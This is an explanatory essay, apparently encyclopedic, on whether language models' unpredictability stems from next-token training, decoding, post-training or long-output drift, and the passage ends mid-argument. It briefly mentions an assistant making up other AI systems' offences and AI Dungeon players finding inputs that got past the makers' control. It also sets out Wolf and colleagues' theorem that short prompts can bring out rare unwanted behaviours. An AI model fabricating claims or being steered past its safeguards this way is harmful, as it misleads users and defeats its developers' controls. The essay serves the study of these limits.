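# Are language models unpredictable because of how they are trained?

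## How language models are trained, and what "unpredictable" means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given an opening, it produces the next word or part of a word, then the one after that, until it stops. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When someone asks one of these assistants a question, the question is the opening and the answer is the continuation.

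Both the people who use language models and the people who build them often call them unpredictable. The same question asked twice can get different answers, a small change of wording can change what an answer claims, and companies sometimes discover that a model has a habit nobody planned. A popular explanation attributes all this to how the models learn, which is mostly by predicting enormous amounts of unlabelled text. Whether that's right depends on what "unpredictable" means and on what else happens before a user sees an answer.

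### From raw text to an answer

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token in Anthropic's model Claude is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model gives a probability to each possible next token at every position in the text. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself provides the correct answers.

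*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a law article on AI and copyright, uses the opening "The dog barked at the". Suppose a model gives 60% to "cat", 30% to "car" and 10% to "moon". These probabilities are its next-token distribution after that text. (A real distribution gives every token in the vocabulary at least a small probability.) The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "cat", the penalty is $-\log_2 0.6$, about 0.74 bits. If it continues with "moon", the penalty is 3.32 bits. Pretraining reduces the average penalty over all the training text, so a model that gave nearly all the probability to "cat" would get a large penalty each time the next token was "car".

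Training gives the model an estimate of how text usually goes. A high probability therefore means that a continuation is typical, not that it is correct (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes its data and code along with its models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of the team's largest model, which has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The model was trained to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages, and then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that the team's own software generated them, but the model still learns to predict the next token in this text.

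Pretraining leaves a base model, which can continue almost any text and is not much good at following instructions. A base model that receives a question may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common in text. Turning it into an assistant is the job of later training, or post-training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard recipe:

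1. The developers train the model on good example answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, people rank them, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict the rankings.
3. An algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Training practice varies. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers often skip the human rankings and reward the model for correct answers. For its largest model, the K2 Team reversed the usual order. It ran reinforcement learning (training on rewards) first, on five separate kinds of task, and then trained the model on example answers. The two stages took 13.3 days of running time in total.

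Later training changes the distribution itself. Aboulalaâ gives the ideal result of the third step: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the old probabilities. Suppose people like "cat" as the ending of the dog sentence, so that $r/\beta$ is 2 for "cat" and 0 for the others. The weight on "cat" grows by a factor of about 7.4, and the probabilities change from 60/30/10 to roughly 92/6/2. Because the rule multiplies the old probability, a continuation that starts at zero stays at zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, likewise explains that the method reshapes attempts a model already makes and can do nothing with an attempt that never occurs.

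### Choosing the word

After training, the model's parameters are fixed. Each time the unmodified base model is given "The dog barked at the", it should in theory produce the same list of probabilities, in this case 60/30/10. A separate step, called decoding, then picks a word from the list, and there are several rules for doing this.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so the model always writes that the dog barks at the cat. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart, without aiming, at a line divided into pieces of 60, 30 and 10 centimetres, one for each word, and writing down the word whose piece the dart hits.

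Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities turn into 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, and dividing by that total gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, a temperature above 1 flattens it, and as the temperature falls towards zero the rule turns into greedy decoding.

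Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 100%. With $p = 0.9$, "cat" and "car" reach the threshold exactly, so "moon" is dropped and the other two rise to 67% and 33%. With $p = 0.95$, "moon" is kept. The size of the group depends on the text so far, which the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains is the advantage over keeping a fixed number of candidates.

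The table compares these rules. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a distribution is; it is zero when only one outcome is possible. The last column is the chance that two separate runs pick the same word.

| Decoding rule | cat | car | moon | Entropy | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 | 46% |
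| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.86 | 65% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.50 | 37% |
| Top-p 0.9, temperature 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.92 | 56% |
| Top-p 0.95, temperature 0.6 | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0.79 | 64% |

According to Aboulalaâ, the last row uses the settings that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports for its own models. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't disclose the settings for their chat products, though all three set the temperature to 1 by default for programmers who call their models directly. Developers avoid greedy decoding for chat assistants because the text comes out flat and tends to repeat in loops.

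Whichever rule is used, the chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text. This repeats for each token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

Serving is the last stage, in which the company runs the model on shared computers that answer many people at once and wraps it in a product. Lemley and Cooper point out that products such as ChatGPT and Claude also process the user's prompt and may filter the output, so users never interact with the model alone. Serving can also make greedy decoding inconsistent. Anthropic warns its customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, because of the system running the model rather than random sampling.

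### Three things called unpredictability

Run-to-run variation means that the same model gives different outputs for the same input. For example, one person might ask an assistant to name a puppy and get "Biscuit", while a friend who sends the same request gets "Maple". *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing the prose of language models, can send one prompt five times and show the results side by side, or send it at six temperatures from 0 to 2. In *LLMbench*, a prompt about the novelist Calvino produced 456 words with a vocabulary diversity of 48% at temperature 0, and 382 words with a diversity of 61% at temperature 2.

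Prompt sensitivity is a large change in output after a small change in input. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) lists three ways a person might ask for the capital of Scotland: "Which city serves as the capital of Scotland?", "What is the capital of Scotland?" and just "capital scotland". Few people would notice choosing between them. A model that answered "Edinburgh" to two of these and "Glasgow" to the other would be sensitive to the prompt. *LLMbench* has a separate mode that tests for this by making small edits to a prompt and showing which ones change the response most.

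Another kind of unpredictability is unforeseen behaviour, a regular tendency that the developers did not expect before they saw it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. A single mention was harmless, but the habit grew from one model generation to the next until it was hard to miss. OpenAI eventually traced it to training incentives. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company shut off a personality setting, removed a faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

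Abilities can also appear unexpectedly. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that the average prediction penalty falls smoothly enough for developers to plan for it as they add parameters, data and computing. Particular skills need not improve as smoothly. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Those models are old and three-digit addition is trivial for current ones, but the example still shows that forecasting how well a model will predict text overall is different from forecasting what it will be able to do.

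A system can have any of these without the others. A program that ignores its input and draws "cat", "car" or "moon" with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% varies from run to run, but rewording the prompt doesn't affect it and its behaviour doesn't surprise its author. A model using greedy decoding, on one machine with fixed settings, can give the same answer every time to each of the three Scotland questions, yet answer one of them differently from the other two. The goblin habit was a steady tendency that OpenAI's staff could forecast quite well once they knew about it.

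Their causes may differ too. Aboulalaâ attributes run-to-run variation to the random draw, and says prompt sensitivity arises because different openings lead to different chains of tokens. Neither cause explains a model's preference for goblins.

### Predicting a model and controlling it

Predicting a model's outputs and controlling them are separate problems, though Ganguli and colleagues group them together when they describe the outputs of large models as "difficult to predict or control". A casino can't control where the ball lands on a roulette wheel, but it can predict its yearly income from the wheel very well. Likewise, someone who knows the 60/30/10 distribution can't say what the next run will produce, but can say that 1,000 runs will contain 600 cats, give or take 30.

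An operator can also control a model's output without predicting it. A filter that deletes any reply containing the word "goblin" works even if its operator can't predict when the word will appear. OpenAI did something similar with its coding tool Codex by adding an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins or certain other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

Sometimes the people who can predict a system are not the ones who are supposed to control it. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a version of GPT-3 that the game's makers had adapted. Players worked out which inputs would get it to discuss any subject, so the game was fairly predictable to them even though its makers had lost control of it.

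Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has also stopped letting customers change the decoding settings on some models. On Opus 4.8, a request that sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe similar errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. Customers can no longer lower the temperature on these models to get steadier answers.

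### What "inherent" could mean

People who blame the training method tend to say that unpredictability is inherent in it. This can mean three things, which a comparison with petrol cars helps distinguish.

A kind of unpredictability is inherent in the strict sense if it follows from the training objective, so that any model that predicted text well would have it. Carbon dioxide is inherent to burning petrol in the same sense, because no engine design can prevent it.

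Some unpredictability may be common in models that learn by predicting text, yet avoidable with a different decoding rule, better later training or more careful serving. Similarly, petrol engines are loud, but a silencer removes most of the noise.

If any system that could handle such a wide range of requests would be about as hard to predict as a language model, then the difficulty is real but the training method isn't the reason for it. Replacing next-token prediction with another method would then not make the model easier to predict. Similarly, petrol and electric cars both need a long distance to stop from 100 kilometres an hour, so what powers the car isn't the reason.

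An argument for one of these claims is often weak support for another. For instance, if every current language model varies from run to run, that is good evidence that variation is usual, but very little evidence about whether it's avoidable.

### Five places to put the blame

There are five main views of where the unpredictability comes from. They overlap, and someone could hold one view about run-to-run variation and another about goblins.

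- The training objective is responsible, because a model that learns to predict text learns a whole spread of continuations for every opening, including ones that nobody wanted or thought of.
- The trouble comes from producing text one token at a time, since every choice becomes part of the input for the next and an early slip can carry a long answer somewhere else.
- Sampling and serving are to blame: the trained model is a fixed object, and the variation enters when a decoding rule and a shared computer system turn its probabilities into text.
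- Later training decides the matter, by narrowing or reshaping the distribution that pretraining left behind and sometimes by adding habits of its own.
- Critics of the models are trying to predict the wrong thing, and behaviour that looks erratic word by word is fairly regular at the level of a model's character.

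## The case that unpredictability comes from learning to predict text

Even if pretraining worked perfectly, with unlimited text, a model of any size and no mistakes in the learning, the model still could not predict with certainty how "The dog barked at the" ends, because the texts it learned from continue the phrase in different ways. People who blame the training objective therefore argue that a language model is uncertain because it has learned its task well, so more training of the same kind will not make it certain.

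### Why the best predictor still gives 60/30/10

Suppose the opening appears 1,000 times in the training text, and "cat" follows it 600 times, "car" 300 times and "moon" 100 times. If $p_i$ is the true share of word $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it, the average prediction penalty is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Researchers call the left side the cross-entropy loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text itself, and no change to the model can alter it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It can't fall below zero. Because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

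$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i (q_i - p_i) \;=\; 0,$$

and the two sides are equal only when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. So the lowest average penalty goes to the model that gives exactly 60/30/10, and every other set of probabilities costs more.

| Model's probabilities (cat / car / moon) | Average penalty, in bits | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.30 | 0 |
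| 70 / 20 / 10 | 1.34 | 0.04 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 2.68 | 1.38 |

The models in the first and last rows give the highest probability to the same word, but the last model's penalty is more than twice as large because it is more confident.

The spread is "inherent" in the strict sense, since any model that predicted this text well would have it. Extra computing power doesn't remove it. Ganguli and colleagues note that the loss can't fall below the entropy of the data, though that entropy is hard to estimate in advance. A bigger model gets closer to 60/30/10 and then stops improving.

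However, when text nearly always continues in one way, as after "The capital of Scotland is", the best predictor is also nearly certain. The spread in its predictions comes from the people who wrote the text, and the training objective only makes the model copy that spread.

### How many texts fit in 130 bits

Entropies add up along a text. If each of 100 tokens has an entropy of 1.3 bits given the tokens before it, the whole passage has an entropy of 130 bits. A passage drawn at random from such a model has a probability of roughly $2^{-130}$, and there are roughly $2^{130}$ such passages (more than $10^{39}$), which information theorists call the typical set.

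The total penalty varies somewhat between sampled passages. With 60/30/10 probabilities at every position, the penalty for one token has a standard deviation of 0.81 bits, so the total over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of about 8 bits. Nearly all sampled passages have total penalties between 114 and 146 bits.

The most likely passage consists of the top choice at all 100 tokens and has a probability of $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. It is about $10^{17}$ times likelier than a typical passage, but nobody would ever see it come up by chance. Two runs would match on all 100 tokens about twice in $10^{34}$ attempts.

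Some positions in real text, such as the end of a long word, a closing bracket or the word after "the United States of", have almost no entropy, and later training usually narrows the distribution further. But even at 0.3 bits per token instead of 1.3, a 100-token passage has 30 bits of entropy, or about a billion typical versions, so two sampled answers of that length should differ in wording.

### Smooth averages and surprising particulars

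So far the argument explains run-to-run variation. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made the classic statement of the wider case in 2022. They described a "paradoxical combination" in large models, whose loss is predictable but whose particular abilities, inputs and outputs are not.

Scaling laws make a language model's loss predictable. Across several orders of magnitude, the loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of training, with only tiny deviations. Ganguli and colleagues compare these three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because adding too little of one limits what the others can do. Companies build such large models partly because they can plan improvements in this way.

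To explain the unpredictable half, they offer an analogy with weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any single day. The loss is likewise easier to forecast than any one skill, because it averages over everything people write, and each skill affects only a tiny part of that. Suppose that one token in a million is part of the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 80%. The loss on those tokens falls by 6.3 bits, but the average loss falls by only 6.3 millionths of a bit, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

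Their paper gave three examples, one of which was GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition from under 1% to 8% to 80%. In the second, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. In the third, a Google model that writes programs solved 6% of a set of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

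Inputs are also open-ended, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it, and no test can cover every request. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues had their models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they think nobody should give to a language model. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an existing risk score. It was also biased in the same way as COMPAS: when the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had intended the models to acquire either the ability or the bias.

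A model's response to a fixed input can also be surprising. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant to say something offensive, it listed other AI systems' offences, some of which it had made up.

All of this fits a remark in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The training objective sets a target for average performance, and many different sets of abilities can produce the same average.

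### The dispute over sudden abilities

The most criticized part of this case is the claim that abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. If each digit is independently right with probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.2% to 3% to 33% to 77%, so a smooth improvement looks like a sudden jump.

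They tested this on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect. They then reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option is the model's first choice.

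In reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) concludes that a smooth score can hide a real jump. One smooth score is the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On a four-option test with the answers spread evenly, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5, while a model that always gives 25% to each option averages 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. The paper also concludes that some jumps remain under continuous scores that do measure the ability to tell right options from wrong ones. It proposes defining an emergent ability as one that models with a higher pretraining loss lack and models with a lower loss have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) traces this part of the debate. *Emergent Abilities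 in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, and lists modular arithmetic and French-English translation among the tasks where they remain.

The most informative evidence since then comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained many, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the training data. On an addition task, they trained 200 models at each size, and the results fell into two clusters, models that could handle longer sums than they had trained on and models that could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

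They saw something similar in real language models. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, a small model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the top layer of each, and continued training them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the models scored near zero because they never learned the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them reached roughly the guessing level or better. A version three times as large reached that level consistently at 10%.

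The two groups still appeared with a continuous score, which counts against the idea that scoring explains everything. The general pretraining loss of the 80 models had a smooth distribution with a single peak, so the two groups could not be distinguished by loss alone.

Another of their experiments shows why this can happen. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit two rules equally well, the correct one about sentence structure and a cruder one about word order, so the training objective did not favor either and which one a model learned depended on chance. Most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences for which the two rules give different answers, while some learned the cruder rule and scored 0%.

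These are small or partly reset models, because training a frontier model 80 times would be too expensive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested, with accuracy jumping while the loss changes smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a single training run contains many abrupt changes, most of which are hidden when researchers average all the data into one loss curve.

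Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the early examples, and their result is useful for forecasting, because someone who knows which task to track and scores it on a fine scale can anticipate progress. But the rest of the case still holds, because their method needs a task that somebody has already thought of, and nobody was tracking the models' predictions about defendants. The work on random seeds also shows that results on even a known task can differ from one training run to the next.

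### The curse of ambiguity

The loss-minimising argument describes a perfect learner, and real models fall short of it. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) found that the more continuations an opening allows, the worse a model learns their distribution.

They measure ambiguity as the effective number of options, 2 raised to the entropy in bits. For the dog sentence this is $2^{1.3}$, or about 2.5 words. They do the mathematics for a simpler case in which $k$ words are equally likely and all others are impossible.

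They analyse the last layer of the network. By that point the model has turned the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, and the last layer converts this list into probabilities for the $d$ tokens of the vocabulary, using a table of $h \times d$ parameters. The number of openings whose distributions this table can store is proportional to

$$\frac{hd}{k}$$

All the openings share one table, so each one the model stores adds a little noise to the others. An opening with $k$ possible continuations changes $k$ entries of the output and adds $k$ times as much noise as an opening with one. With $n$ openings the noise has a variance of about $nk/hd$, and recall fails when the noise overwhelms the signal. So a table that can hold a million openings with one continuation each can hold only about 100,000 with ten each.

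Training on samples causes a second problem. A model never sees "60% cat, 30% car, 10% moon". It sees "cat" in one text, "car" in another, and each time the software nudges the probabilities towards the word that happened to come up. These nudges never quite cancel out. In the simplified model they leave a permanent error, measured as KL divergence, of

$$\frac{k-1}{4k}$$

With one possible continuation the error is zero, because every sample is the same. With two it is 0.125, with ten it is 0.225, and it approaches 0.25 as $k$ grows. These numbers depend on the simplified set-up, so they matter less than the pattern, which is that a certain continuation adds no noise and a few options are enough to produce most of the error.

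Zucchet and colleagues checked this on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it on 100 million tokens of artificial text generated from word statistics in a collection of children's stories, so they knew the true probabilities. Among openings that occurred equally often, the model did worse on the more ambiguous ones. It consistently gave some probability to words that could not follow, which made its distribution more spread out than the true one. When they trained it on the true probabilities instead of samples, the fit improved for ambiguous openings and barely changed for openings where the next word was certain, as the theory predicts.

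Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so the researchers used a 13-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, as a stand-in and compared the 1-billion-parameter version with it. The same pattern appeared, but less clearly. The stand-in is imperfect, and natural text has structure that helps a model learn rare openings from similar ones. The problem is smaller in larger models, but it never quite goes away.

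This strengthens the case, since a model's spread may include options that no writer would have chosen, as well as those writers did choose. But it is weaker evidence that text prediction in particular is the cause, because the results apply to any neural network that outputs probabilities for a list of options. Text happens to have many points where many options are possible.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

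The strongest mathematical claim on this side comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), who proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, an input exists that makes a behaviour likely, however rare it was to begin with.

Their starting point is that pretraining text comes from many sources, and each source has its own habits. A model that reproduces the text as a whole reproduces this mixture. Wolf and colleagues sort the sources into two groups by some behaviour and write the model's distribution over whole texts as

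$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

where $P_-$ is the part that shows the unwanted behaviour, $P_+$ is the rest and $\alpha$ is the share of $P_-$ before the model receives any input. As a harmless example, let the behaviour be writing in rhyming verse, and let $\alpha$ be one in a million. Every sentence gets a score between −1 (verse) and +1 (prose).

Two more quantities complete the set-up. The first, $\gamma$, is a negative number that limits how well $P_-$ can score on average, whatever the input. Here it is −1, because this part of the mixture always writes verse. The other, $\beta$, measures how easily one can tell the two parts apart. A sentence drawn from $P_-$ is more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, and $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average natural logarithm of that ratio. The theorem then states that some input of

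$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$ one cares to choose.

With $\alpha$ at one in a million, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the three logarithms are 13.8, 2.3 and 1.4. They add up to 17.5, and dividing by 5 gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough to bring the expected score below −0.9.

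The proof is based on ordinary updating on evidence. Each sentence of verse in the input multiplies the odds in favour of $P_-$ by about $e^5$, or 148.

| Sentences of verse in the input | Weight of $P_-$ in what comes next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

A model that has just read four sentences of verse can be expected to continue in verse, because predicting text well requires working out from the opening what kind of text it is. The same ability lets a model answer a French question in French. It also makes some prompt sensitivity a direct result of the training objective, because a change of wording is evidence about the text's source.

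Because the required length depends on the logarithm of the behaviour's probability, making the behaviour a million times rarer still, at one in a trillion, would lengthen the input by only about three sentences. Suppressing a behaviour without eliminating it therefore gives little protection. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, using behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20 per sentence. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, these estimates give a required length of about one to seven sentences. The researchers could not extract the real $P_-$ from a model, so they used a copy trained to show the behaviour instead.

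### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the model's parameters are frozen, which is true of nearly every deployed model. But it leaves out everything around the model, such as a filter on the output, which isn't part of $P$. Wolf and colleagues suggest that methods which intervene in the model's internal workings as it runs might fix the weakness. They do extend the proof to a few simple defences. If an operator picks the best of 100 answers, for example, the required input grows by $\log(100)/\beta$, which is less than one sentence when $\beta$ is 5.

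The assumption about small probabilities is much stronger than it looks. Some behaviours with a non-zero probability can't be brought out by any input, so a popular summary of the result, that all of them can, is false if taken literally. For example, the program that ignores its input and draws one of the three words at random always has a one-in-ten chance of writing "moon".

The theorem doesn't apply to this program because no part of it always writes "moon". If such a part had a fixed share $\alpha$ of the mixture, the probability of $n$ moons in a row could never fall below $\alpha$, but that probability is $0.1^n$, which shrinks towards zero. So for the theorem to apply, a behaviour needs more than a small chance at each step: it has to belong to a part of the mixture that keeps behaving the same way after any input, and the model has to treat the input as evidence for that part.

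Real models meet these assumptions to some degree, since they pick up a style or a role from their input. But they may also discount some of what they read or drop a role halfway through, and either would violate the assumptions. In an experiment on a Llama chat model, Wolf and colleagues found that its output shifted in about the way their formula predicts, at a length of around three sentences. That is good evidence that the mixture is a useful approximation for that model, which is now several generations old, and for the behaviours they tried. The experiment doesn't show whether the approximation also holds after later training designed to make a model resist such shifts.

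Then there is the question of which inputs people actually write. The theorem guarantees that a suitable input exists, and a companion result shows that most sufficiently long texts drawn from $P_-$ will do. Neither gives the chance that an ordinary input has this effect. A short calculation does, if ordinary inputs resemble texts drawn from $P_+$. Averaged over such texts, the ratio $P_-(x)/P_+(x)$ is at most 1, because

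$$\sum_x P_+(x)\,\frac{P_-(x)}{P_+(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x P_-(x) \;=\; 1$$

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach a million at most one time in a million. So when $\alpha$ is one in a million, fewer than about one in a million ordinary inputs would raise the odds of verse to even. For a user with ordinary requests, the behaviour stays about as rare as before. This limit doesn't apply to someone who deliberately looks for the exceptions, and a service with a billion requests a day could still receive up to a thousand such inputs daily.

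### Different words, same answer

The loss-minimising argument proves that a good text predictor has a spread-out distribution wherever text is spread out, and none of the later evidence weakens that conclusion. But entropy counts every difference between tokens, whether or not it matters. If a 100-token answer about the capital of Scotland has a billion typical versions and they all name Edinburgh, the wording has about 30 bits of entropy and the choice of city has none. Anything determined by a text, such as the city it names or whether it recommends surgery, has at most as much entropy as the text, and often far less.

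Answers with low entropy can also be dangerous. A model that states the correct dose of a medicine 99% of the time and a dangerous one 1% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits on that question. The dog sentence has 16 times as much entropy, but a continuation in which the dog barks at the car is harmless.

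## The case that producing text word by word makes long outputs drift

A language model writing a ten-page report on a medicine has thousands of chances to make a mistake, compared with one main chance when it only states the dose. Every token it writes also becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that this makes language models unreliable over long outputs and that more training can't fix it.

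### A small chance of error, many times over

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, drew a tree of all the token sequences a model could write, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time. An answer of 1,000 tokens, which is about a page and a half, is correct 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts.

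| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When the error rate per token, $e$, is small, the chance of success halves every $0.69/e$ tokens. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives this half-life as about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 700 at 0.1%.

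In his slide, LeCun calls autoregressive models, which write one token after another, "doomed". In the original post, whose text survives on a Japanese page called *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he granted that training can make $e$ smaller but said that it can't eliminate the problem. As the table shows, a model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much before it is as likely to fail, but its chance of success still falls as the output gets longer.

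The formula counts errors but doesn't explain why one error should make the later text worse. The usual explanation is a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias. In pretraining, the model only continues text that already exists, but when it answers a question, it continues its own text, mistakes included. Suppose a model commenting on a chess game writes that Black has lost a queen when the queen is still on the board. This mistake is rare in chess books, so the model has seen few examples of how to continue after it. It may treat the queen as gone, and its next comments will then be even less like those in chess books.

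### What LeCun blames

LeCun objects to how language models generate text, not to learning from unlabelled data. In the Harvard lecture he said that self-supervised learning had "taken over the world", and he wants more of it. His proposed system also learns without labels, but it predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel.

His emphasis has changed since then. In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences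 such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language.

He still objects to the method itself. At a computer vision conference in September, he advised researchers to stop working on language models. According to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese version of the talk, he said no reasoning happens inside the network while it produces a single token, and that models compensate by writing far more tokens than the answer needs.

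LeCun's praise for language models' performance in code and mathematics is hard to reconcile with the slide. Programs and proofs are often long, and one wrong step can ruin them, so the formula suggests that language models should do especially badly at them. He could answer that $e$ is tiny when the sequence is predictable. But then the limit depends on how predictable the material is, and a long answer about something predictable would be safe.

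### What the formula takes for granted

Writing one word at a time doesn't introduce errors by itself. The probability of a whole text is exactly the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

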